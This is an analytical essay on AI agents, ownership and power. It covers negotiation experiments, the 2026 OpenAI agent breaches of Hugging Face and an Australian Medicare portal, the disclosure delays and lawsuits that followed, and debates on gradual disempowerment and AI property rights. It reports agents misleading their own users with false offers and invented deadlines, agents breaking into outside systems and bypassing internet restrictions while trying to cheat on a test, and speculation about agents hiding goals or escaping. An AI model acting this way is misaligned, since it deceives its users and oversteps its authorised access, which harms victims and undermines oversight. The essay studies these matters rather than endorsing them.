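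*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes what it calls early evidence that people with weaker agents lose. It discusses two remedies, a basic agent for everybody and a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. If so, people with good agents and people with mediocre ones might both gain at the expense of the platforms' owners.

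### Agents that mislead their own users

The largest and most recent of these experiments, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. It compares an agent that has only a written description of its user's wishes with an agent that can consult the user during the negotiation. Another model played the user. Both sides of each negotiation used the same model, so the experiment cannot compare strong agents with weak ones.

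The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was about 36% in a game over the price of one item and 26% in a game over the division of $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss once they make a deal. There was no significant gain in two games with several kinds of goods to divide. An opening conversation with the user accounted for about half the average gain. A user who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

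However, in 14.3% of the games the agent misled or pressured its own user. It misreported the other side's offer, falsely claimed to have sent a counteroffer, or invented a deadline. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents did this even to the passive user, in 8.6% of games. In one of those games the agent announced a counteroffer, accepted the other side's offer instead, and then blamed "the system".

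Agents misled the other side in 5.5% of games, less often than they misled their own users. This does not mean they are more loyal to their opponents than to their users. The user cannot see the negotiation and depends entirely on what the agent reports in private. The third model that judged the transcripts also checked for somewhat different kinds of misconduct toward users and opponents.

Pan and colleagues found practically no correlation between misconduct and payouts. If agents had misled their users to help the other agent, the misled users should have earned less, so the pattern looks more like carelessness than like agents siding with each other. Still, an owner who delegates a negotiation cannot rely on the agent's report of how it went.

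Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, blame the way developers build and test agents. The usual test has one person, whom the agent should help. A negotiating agent must protect one person from whoever it is talking to, but ordinary helpfulness tests count helping that other party as a success. According to Liu (2026), in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, Li and Shi found that better instructions and further training mostly traded fewer leaks of private information for more needless refusals.

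### A taste for AI prose

Owners and non-owners would have a stronger reason to stand together if agents favoured other AIs over people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models write alternatives to human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. They made each choice with the descriptions in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Human research assistants were given the same choices without knowing who had written what.

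The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI-written text.

| AI-written text | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap between the models' preferences and people's is very large for products, where people clearly preferred the human-written advertisements, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. If the models were just responding to better writing, people should have shared their preference. But only 13 people took part, six for each type of text, and Laurito and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. The models are also old now. In the film test, they wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so the two texts could differ in content as well as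 style.

Nobody told the models which texts an AI had written. They may have preferred a certain kind of prose, in which case a person who writes like a language model would benefit just as much. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which AI prose improves a model's opinion of whatever the prose describes. They also consider that models may penalise signs of an author's class, race or nationality, which AI prose mostly lacks. Loyalty would require the model to recognise the other party as an AI and favour it for that reason.

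Changing the label while keeping the text the same is a better test of loyalty. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) did this with literary passages, which human and AI judges compared for style. Without labels, people chose the AI-written passage 55.3% of the time. Labels shifted the choices of both people and models toward passages that carried a human author's name. Models loyal to other AIs should have shifted toward passages labelled as AI-written. However, judging literature is very different from doing business, and a model might treat a trading partner differently from an author.

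A preference for AI prose would mostly divide people from each other, because a person or firm selling with an AI-written advertisement would gain at the expense of a seller who wrote their own. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for what people would have to pay for AI writing help so that other people's agents don't pass them over. That money would go to AI developers. The buyer might lose too, because their agent would be choosing by prose style instead of price or quality.

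In a more speculative scenario, agents would trade mainly with each other and leave out human workers and businesses. Non-owners would lose first, and owners would have little reason to object as long as they still received the agents' earnings.

### What small stakes can show

Short tasks are a reasonable way to measure skill. In Anthropic's market, the gap between models appeared among colleagues who had little reason to bargain hard. They were trading household goods, and some had asked their agents to be nice. The experiments cannot show whether such a gap would grow or close over years. People who see that they are losing money can switch to a better agent, and businesses can learn which tricks work. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, neither the agents nor the environment adapted to past events.

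Small-stakes tests reveal much less about loyalty. An agent with goals of its own would gain almost nothing by cheating its user over a folding bike, and it would risk being caught and retrained. We would therefore expect both a loyal agent and a patient disloyal one to behave well in a small test. The closest any agent in Anthropic's market came to acting for itself was buying the ping-pong balls for $3 after its user told it to buy itself a present. Agents have since broken rules outside the laboratory with far more at stake.

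The most direct evidence against the view that ownership divides the human side would be a long experiment with real money in which people with weak agents, or none, ended up no worse off than in a market without agents. The chip experiment comes closest to this design because it included groups without AI. Anthropic had no run in which employees haggled for themselves, so the Haiku users may have done worse than the Opus users but still better than they would have done without an agent.

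The opposing view, that ownership ties agents to human interests, would be much weaker if agents gave away their users' money to other AIs. Researchers could test this by sending agents identical offers, half under a human name and half under an AI's, and checking whether the AI gets better terms. It would weaken the view just as much if two agents regularly settled on terms bad for both of their users, especially if they did so more often as the sums grew.

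## What OpenAI did when its agents broke into other systems

In those experiments, a dishonest agent could do little damage, and its owner would have had little to hide. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents, which it was running in an internal test of their hacking ability.

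### July at Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and had reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

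OpenAI gave its own chronology on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to unusual activity inside its own network, and on 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

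OpenAI disclosed the breach only one day after recognizing it, but it was slow to recognize it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let testing resume. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know what the other team had seen in May.

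OpenAI therefore had the right to stop its agents at any point, and some of its staff had a reason to, but the people with the authority to do so never learned of that reason. The company has since changed its rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

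OpenAI also had better safeguards than it used. It found afterwards that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. It also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These figures probably overstate the safeguards a little, because they are OpenAI's own and it improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Still, paying customers had protections that strangers on the internet did not. The reason is partly innocent, since a test of what a model can do needs fewer restraints. But unlike a customer who suffers harm, Hugging Face could not put pressure on OpenAI by cancelling a contract.

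Nobody gained from the attack itself. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI reports that this did not improve their score. OpenAI stood to gain speed by testing without the safeguards. Hugging Face bore much of the harm, because the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also harmed OpenAI by reading 956 secrets stored on its own systems, as Axios recounts. An owner harmed by its own agents wants control back whether or not it cares about anyone else.

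### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' August report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company also quarantined the research model that had led the attack and moved staff to security and alignment.

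OpenAI describes the work as coming "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but does not give a total. It has said that reviewing past agent activity costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Over a year that would be about $180 million, or 0.4% of the cash OpenAI was on track to burn in 2026. The share of computing power that goes to alignment is probably the larger sacrifice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, put it at a "low double-digit percentage" after a substantial increase.

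A second pause followed in September. After an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on the 20th, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than the summer pause, because only OpenAI had these test results and it could have released the model anyway, whereas the Hugging Face incident was public by August. But a release would also have carried a large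 legal risk. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) notes that when a safety group sued OpenAI that same week, the company cited the held-back model in its defence.

### The Medicare portal

Another breach happened before the one at Hugging Face but came to light long after it. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. The responsible minister tabled these documents in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

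OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. It wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Its long post of 26 August about Hugging Face does not mention the Medicare portal.

The government was also slow. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Officials also wanted to control when the public found out. On 18 September, the agency's security chief texted the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement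 to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches in late September. On 6 October, after Sam Altman had declined to attend, Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon also agreed that, without OpenAI's email, the breach might never have been discovered.

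The Medicare incident was one of many. OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and by the time of the hearing the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. In November Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that may have entered banks' networks, as Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026) reports.

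### An ally on control, less so on information

Defenders of OpenAI can say it acted as a member of the human side. It stopped profitable work to regain control of its agents, published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes, and held back a product. Critics can say it alone knew what its agents had done to other people and was slow to tell them. The dates of the two breaches help somewhat in judging between these accounts.

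| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim notices without help | Yes, and goes public on 16 July | No |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 21 July | 10 September |
| Time from knowing to telling | 1 day | At least 29 days |

OpenAI disclosed quickly when the victim had already called the police but slowly when the victim knew nothing. We would expect this from an owner that discloses when it is likely to be caught. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), so OpenAI could not count on staying anonymous.

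There are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. The attack on Hugging Face was large, and its agents were still active in OpenAI's own network on 19 July, while the Medicare breach was a small item in a review of billions of runs. A slow, overloaded security team would have produced the same dates as a calculating management. OpenAI's internal messages from August and early September would help show which explanation is right, and state and federal investigators may be able to get them.

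OpenAI's own framework for disclosing incidents, published on 16 September, offers a more lenient test of its delay. According to news reports, it calls for OpenAI to report an incident publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email to Services Australia. The framework did not exist yet, but it suggests that OpenAI came to think a month was too long. When another agent got into a New South Wales government system around the start of October, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. Australian politicians were about to question the company at the time, so this does not show how quickly it would report an incident without that scrutiny.

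Anthropic's conduct complicates the comparison. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The models should have been in a simulation but had real internet access because of a faulty setup at Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it later halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

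All three disclosures followed the news about Hugging Face. A company that confesses after a rival attracts less attention, which gives companies a reason to wait. But Anthropic may not have looked for breaches earlier, rather than having kept them secret. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no Australian breaches. An owner that never checks what its agents have done helps the victims no more than one that conceals it.

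So OpenAI's interests matched the public's well on control but poorly on information, much as the owner and non-owners in the three-player example agreed on control but not on money. The pauses are evidence of a shared interest, but they came after an attack that had also exposed OpenAI's secrets. We can infer little from them about how an owner would act if its agents' misconduct hurt only other people and made the owner money.

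### Lawsuits without the victims

By early December, none of the reported lawsuits over the breaches came from an organisation whose systems the agents had entered. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It claims it was injured because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the hack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

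LASST relies partly on California's Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which punishes people who knowingly enter a computer system without permission. Whether a company "knowingly" enters a system when its agents do so against its instructions is a new question. LASST argues that a developer cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it".

Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta says the Hugging Face hack was the predictable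 result of a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

California is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI told it of more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations and fined both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing its agents' past activity. A court could count far more violations, for instance one for each person misled by a safety claim. Giving up profits might not cost OpenAI much either, because it loses money and the models involved were not on sale. A court order to change how OpenAI trains and tests models would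 probably hurt it most.

The two named defendants are the operating company and the OpenAI Foundation, so part of any penalty would be paid by the Foundation, the owner with the strongest duty to non-owners.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its own inquiry over the summer and sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the FTC was looking at possible violations of consumer protection law, wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and planned to question top executives. Public reports showed no charges as of early December.

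### What a duty to report would change

Suppose that reporting a breach costs an owner an amount C in lawsuits, compensation and lost reputation. If the owner stays silent, outsiders find out with probability p, and the owner then pays C plus a penalty F for having hidden the breach. Silence costs p × (C + F) on average, so an owner who cares only about money will report when

F > C × (1 − p) / p.

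A penalty of one-ninth of C is enough if outsiders have a 90% chance of finding out, but it has to be more than nine times C if the chance is 10%. The Hugging Face breach resembles the 90% case, and Kwon's answer in Sydney suggests that the Medicare breach was closer to the 10% case. The formula leaves out conscience, leaks by staff and the goodwill candour can earn, all of which favour reporting.

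Liability gives an owner a reason to prevent breaches, but it also raises C, so liability alone can make an owner more inclined to keep quiet about a breach once it has happened. In the three-player example, full liability raised the non-owners' share from 0.5 to 3.5 only because everyone could see the 3 units of damage and what caused them. If non-owners had only a 10% chance of finding out whom to sue, they could expect 0.3 units of compensation instead of 3, and their share would be 0.8.

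Laws that require companies to report data breaches do not fill this gap very well. They generally put the duty on the organisation that held the data, on the assumption that intruders will not report themselves. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, so it could not have reported it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the theft of some health statistics would probably fall outside it. Even when an incident is reported, the victim depends on what the state does with the report.

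The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek. On annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, an F that could outweigh a low chance of discovery. However, the Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The European Commission planned to open a formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by KultureGeek, and how the Commission treats internal testing will matter a great deal.

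Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome it. OpenAI has good reason to, because Bonta is now using its own figure of more than 80 incidents against it, and he would have no such figure from a rival that had kept quiet. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage. A lower penalty for companies that report promptly would reduce it further, much as competition authorities treat the first cartel member to confess more leniently than the rest.

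## Whether owners keep control of what they own

OpenAI could still switch off its agents after they broke into Hugging Face. Some writers expect humans to lose control more slowly, over several decades, as agents come to run most of an economy that humans still legally own. If that happens, owners may end up in much the same position as everyone else.

### Landlords and factories

Many people expect humans to do well even after machines do most of the work, because humans own the capital and could live on its returns. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this would not last in a competitive economy, even if humans start out owning everything and nobody uses force.

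Millidge compares humans in this position to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment, so they should have done very well. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without a violent revolution.

One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Farmland gave a safe, modest return. Factories and railways were riskier but paid better and could grow much faster, so industrialists who began with little overtook the old families. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power and AI systems, and people who own today's capital may be slow to switch.

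Millidge doubts that investors can avoid this by buying a small piece of everything. Index funds mostly hold large, established firms, whereas new firms produce most of the growth in an economic upheaval. Outsiders often cannot invest in those new firms, some of which need little outside money. A factory owner could start with a small loan and reinvest the profits, and the founders of a successful app could do much the same.

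Owners also fail to collect everything their capital makes possible. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, and tenants had nowhere else to go, so the landlord could take nearly all the surplus as rent. A factory on the same field might make a little money or a fortune. The industrialist knew much better than the landlord which was likely, and could rent from a neighbour if the landlord asked too much. Millidge thinks AI agents would similarly know more than the humans who finance them and would keep some of the surplus. Even if the amount were small at first, agents that reinvested it would own a growing share of the economy.

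Millidge expects most people to live better than today even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, just as a minor rich person now lives more comfortably than a powerful lord did centuries ago. He also expects human political power to outlast human economic power, perhaps by a long time.

One reader of Millidge's essay objected to the comparison with the aristocracy, saying that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another answered that this average counts only the families who kept their position. Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2% of its population, and far fewer people live on land rents from such estates today. A bigger problem with the comparison is that industrialists could legally own their factories, while AI agents cannot own anything under current law. The leak Millidge describes would therefore require a change in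 the law or a way around it.

A third reader pointed out that aristocrats never acted as a class. In theory they could have blocked industrialisation to protect their position, but many profited from it and some became industrialists. Owners of capital today face a similar choice, since each can gain by investing in agents even if the growth of agents weakens owners as a group.

### Shareholders and managers

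Millidge's last reason is that investors rarely control the firms they own. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this argument about human managers in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them, and counted 44% as controlled by managers. These held 58% of the group's wealth.

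Managers gained this control because so many people held shares. A shareholder with a tiny fraction of a company gains almost nothing by studying its accounts or organising a vote against the board, and the managers know the business far better. Berle and Means concluded that ownership had split in two, with shareholders keeping a claim on profits while managers decided what the company did.

Owners do not always lose control to managers. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer found that families or the state control most large firms in many countries. American shareholders did lose control, but they still earned good returns over the following decades. Managers needed investors' money, and courts, rival bidders and competitors limited how much managers could take.

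Agents could weaken those limits. Millidge expects agents that run firms to know more than their human overseers, act faster and coordinate better with each other. An owner with 100% of the shares could then be as helpless as a small shareholder, because owning more shares would not help them understand what the firm does. OpenAI's Foundation can replace the whole board of the operating company, but that power is useful only if the Foundation learns of a reason to use it.

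Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from firms to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people who feel ignored can strike, withhold money or refuse to fight. If AI can replace people in all these roles, this pressure on institutions weakens, even if no agent attacks anyone or breaks a law.

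The changes could also reinforce each other. Firms that earn more from automated business can spend more on lobbying, and laws that favour automation then help those firms grow. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence.

The closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments need relatively little tax from their citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth is associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. The mechanism is therefore plausible but not established, even in oil states, which seem to fit it best.

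Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to non-owners sooner than to owners. Most people's economic power comes from their work, and they would lose that power when firms stopped needing their work. Owners of agents would still have money, and governments that relied on taxing them would have more reason than before to listen to them. Owners may therefore see little to worry about while non-owners lose influence.

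### A 2% fee

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a small leak could matter. Suppose humans own all capital at the start and it returns 10% a year. Agents manage it, and each year they keep 2% of the assets and reinvest that money at the same 10%. Nobody spends anything. Human wealth then grows by 8% a year and total wealth by 10%, so the human share after t years is

(1.08 / 1.10)^t.

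The human share of the world's wealth falls to one half after about 38 years, even though human wealth has grown almost nineteenfold by then. After a century the share is about 16%.

The result depends heavily on the fee. If agents kept only 0.2%, the human share would take about 380 years to halve, so competition between agents that lowered the fee would help humans a great deal. But if humans spent 3% of their wealth each year and agents spent nothing, the human share would halve in about 27 years.

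Millidge expects faster growth to speed up the process, but whether it does depends on how agents charge. With the same 2% fee on assets, raising the return from 10% to 20% lengthens the time the human share takes to halve from 38 years to 41. If agents instead keep a fifth of the profits, which is also 2% of assets when the return is 10%, doubling the return shortens that time from 38 years to about 20.

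If agents can own nothing, their fee goes to the humans who own them. Suppose humanity consists of savers, who start with 90% of the capital and own no agents, and owners, who start with 10% and own all the agents. The table compares this rule with one that lets agents keep the fee, in which case the owners have to pay it too.

| | Savers | Owners | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 0% |
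| After 38 years, agents keep the fee | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| After 38 years, owners receive the fee | 45% | 55% | 0% |

The savers' share is the same under both rules. Stopping agents from owning property preserves the total human share, but the entire benefit goes to the owners. Savers might still prefer human owners, because governments know how to tax them and they may care about other people. People without savings start with nothing under either rule, and gain only if taxes or a public fund give them some of the money.

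The rule also works only if owners control their agents. An agent that runs a company could spend the profits on computing power for its own purposes while a human still owned every share on paper. If the agents were instead completely loyal, the fee would return to the humans they served, and the humans' share would not fall. A reader of Millidge's essay compared this case to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of the industrialists and workers, devoted to making them richer.

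### Whether owners would notice

The most common reply to Millidge and to Kulveit and colleagues is that owners would see what was happening and change course. In the example, humans still own 83% of capital after ten years. They could dismiss the agents, cap the fee or change the law, and OpenAI's pauses show that an owner sometimes slows down to regain control.

Even savers who see the problem may not be able to fix it. Suppose capital returns only 5% a year without agents, while a saver who keeps an agent earns 8% after the fee. Dismissing the agent would lower that saver's return by 3 percentage points a year and barely raise the human share. Savers could together threaten to leave and bargain for a lower fee, but each would be tempted to let the others do it. If the fee goes to human owners, those owners would be bargaining against the savers.

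Owners also have to learn of the problem, and they would increasingly rely on agents for that. In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, agents misled or pressured their own users in about one game in seven. Owners can reduce this risk by having independent agents audit their agents, as long as the auditors do not share the same faults.

Another reply is that agents would want secure property. Robin Hanson has long argued that AIs would use law to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would put this law at risk. An agent that helped seize human wealth would have to consider that its own might be seized next. The argument is stronger if humans and agents own many firms jointly, because seizing the human shares would disrupt businesses that agents also depend on.

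However, property can be secure for one group while another group loses theirs. European settlers in North America had courts and land titles that protected them from each other while they took land from Native Americans. Agents that could coordinate well might likewise agree to take only from humans. They would need a clear line between agents and humans and confidence that nobody would later move it, which is harder if agents' interests vary as much as Barnett expects.

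Humans as well as agents could threaten owners' property. If a few people owned nearly all the agents, most humans would probably think the distribution unfair and try to change it. Owners who rely on secure property would then face pressure from non-owners long before any agent was strong enough to take that property.

### Freeing the agents

Barnett builds on Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights and proposes letting AI agents own themselves, make contracts and sue. Like them, he considers agents that have goals of their own but are too weak to take over. He expects such agents to hide their goals or try to escape, and thinks legal freedom would give them a safer way to get what they want.

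Barnett's example is an agent that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities are roughly human, theft or fraud might get it caught and switched off, and it could then make no more paperclips. If it can earn money and buy a factory, it does better by trading openly. Barnett does not want to give agents every right they ask for, and he thinks legal freedom is compatible with controls on dangerous agents.

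A critic compared this to handing money to burglars so that they no longer have to break in. Whatever the law allows, some agents will want something it forbids and will have a reason to deceive. For instance, an agent with property might still benefit from secretly releasing a pandemic, because it cannot fall ill. Barnett answered that people also want different things but mostly cooperate, because institutions reward cooperation. The critic thinks this works for people largely because they care about fitting in, which agents may not.

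The disagreement depends on how much of human honesty comes from incentives, and on how long agents remain weak enough for punishment to deter them. Barnett's argument is strongest for agents of roughly human ability. But freedom granted at that stage would be hard to take back later, when the threat of punishment might have weakened.

As in the three-player example, owners of agents would lose most from this rule. Companies that sell chips and electricity would gain new customers. Developers might adapt, for example by charging each new agent for its training, so that it started out in debt to them. Non-owners would gain if free agents were less dangerous, but they would compete for work with agents that could save and invest.

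Barnett argues that the rule does little harm if agents turn out to be loyal, because loyal agents could give their income to humans. But an agent loyal to its developer would presumably give the money to the developer, leaving non-owners no better off than they are now.

### Companies without employees

Argentina has come closest to making law in this area. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a reform of its company law, and President Javier Milei then promoted it in the Financial Times as a way to create "non-human corporations". The bill would recognise an "automated company", which could do business through AI agents without employees.

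Under Argentina's bill, the company would be the legal person and would hold the rights, debts and assets, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains. An AI agent inside the company would own nothing, so the profits would go to the shareholders. Culshaw (2026), in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*, goes further than the bill does by describing it as granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence.

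Readers disagreed about how much human involvement the bill's original text required. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that a board could consist of AI agents, according to iProfesional. Corporate lawyers said an automated company would need a human administrator, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* (July 2026). The bill also makes the company liable for damage its AI systems cause.

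In August the government agreed to tighten the rules. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, said every automated company would need somebody responsible for it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) interprets this as the end of companies with no human involvement. But it also says a legal person could fill the role, and a legal person can be another company. Unless the law requires the chain of responsibility to end with a human, one automated company might be responsible for another.

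By October the minister behind the reform, Federico Sturzenegger, said that humans would supervise while operation would be autonomous, and that Congress had reached a consensus on this. La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026) reports that he called freedom, limited liability and a good tax environment the plan's three pillars. Public reports showed no vote by early December.

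Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose an owner puts 1 unit into an automated company with an 80% chance of earning 2 units and a 20% chance of doing 10 units of damage. The expected result for everyone combined is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so the company should not exist. The owner's expected result is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, because victims bear the other 9 units of damage. Compulsory insurance covering the full 10 units at a fair price would make the venture unprofitable for the owner too.

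Ordinary companies offer the same protection, but they usually have employees who can object, leak documents or go to prison. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a critic of the plan, argues that prison is the strongest deterrent for human executives but would not deter an AI. A human administrator restores some of that deterrent, though probably not much if one person can be the nominal administrator of hundreds of companies.

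The gains would go mainly to people who own agents and can start companies cheaply. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026), about an argument over the bill between Bullrich and a company-law specialist, includes the phrase "so that people with money have more money" in its headline. Argentina hopes to gain investment, but the government told CNA that no companies or investments were yet tied to the bill. Low taxes would also reduce the profits that reach non-owners through the state.

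The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, which members run by voting with digital tokens. A lesser-known provision requires token holders to identify themselves, which would help to keep ownership in human hands. Without it, nobody could tell whether a token holder was a person or an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet. Organisations that prefer anonymity could continue outside the scheme, without its legal benefits. A separate proposal, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and includes rules for identifying their real owners.

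Not all owners of agents support Argentina's approach. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, publicly agreed with Harari's warning. He argues that AI only simulates consciousness and that letting it act unsupervised could cause serious problems. His position also suits Microsoft, which sells AI as a tool and already has all the corporate protection it needs.

### Banning AI personhood

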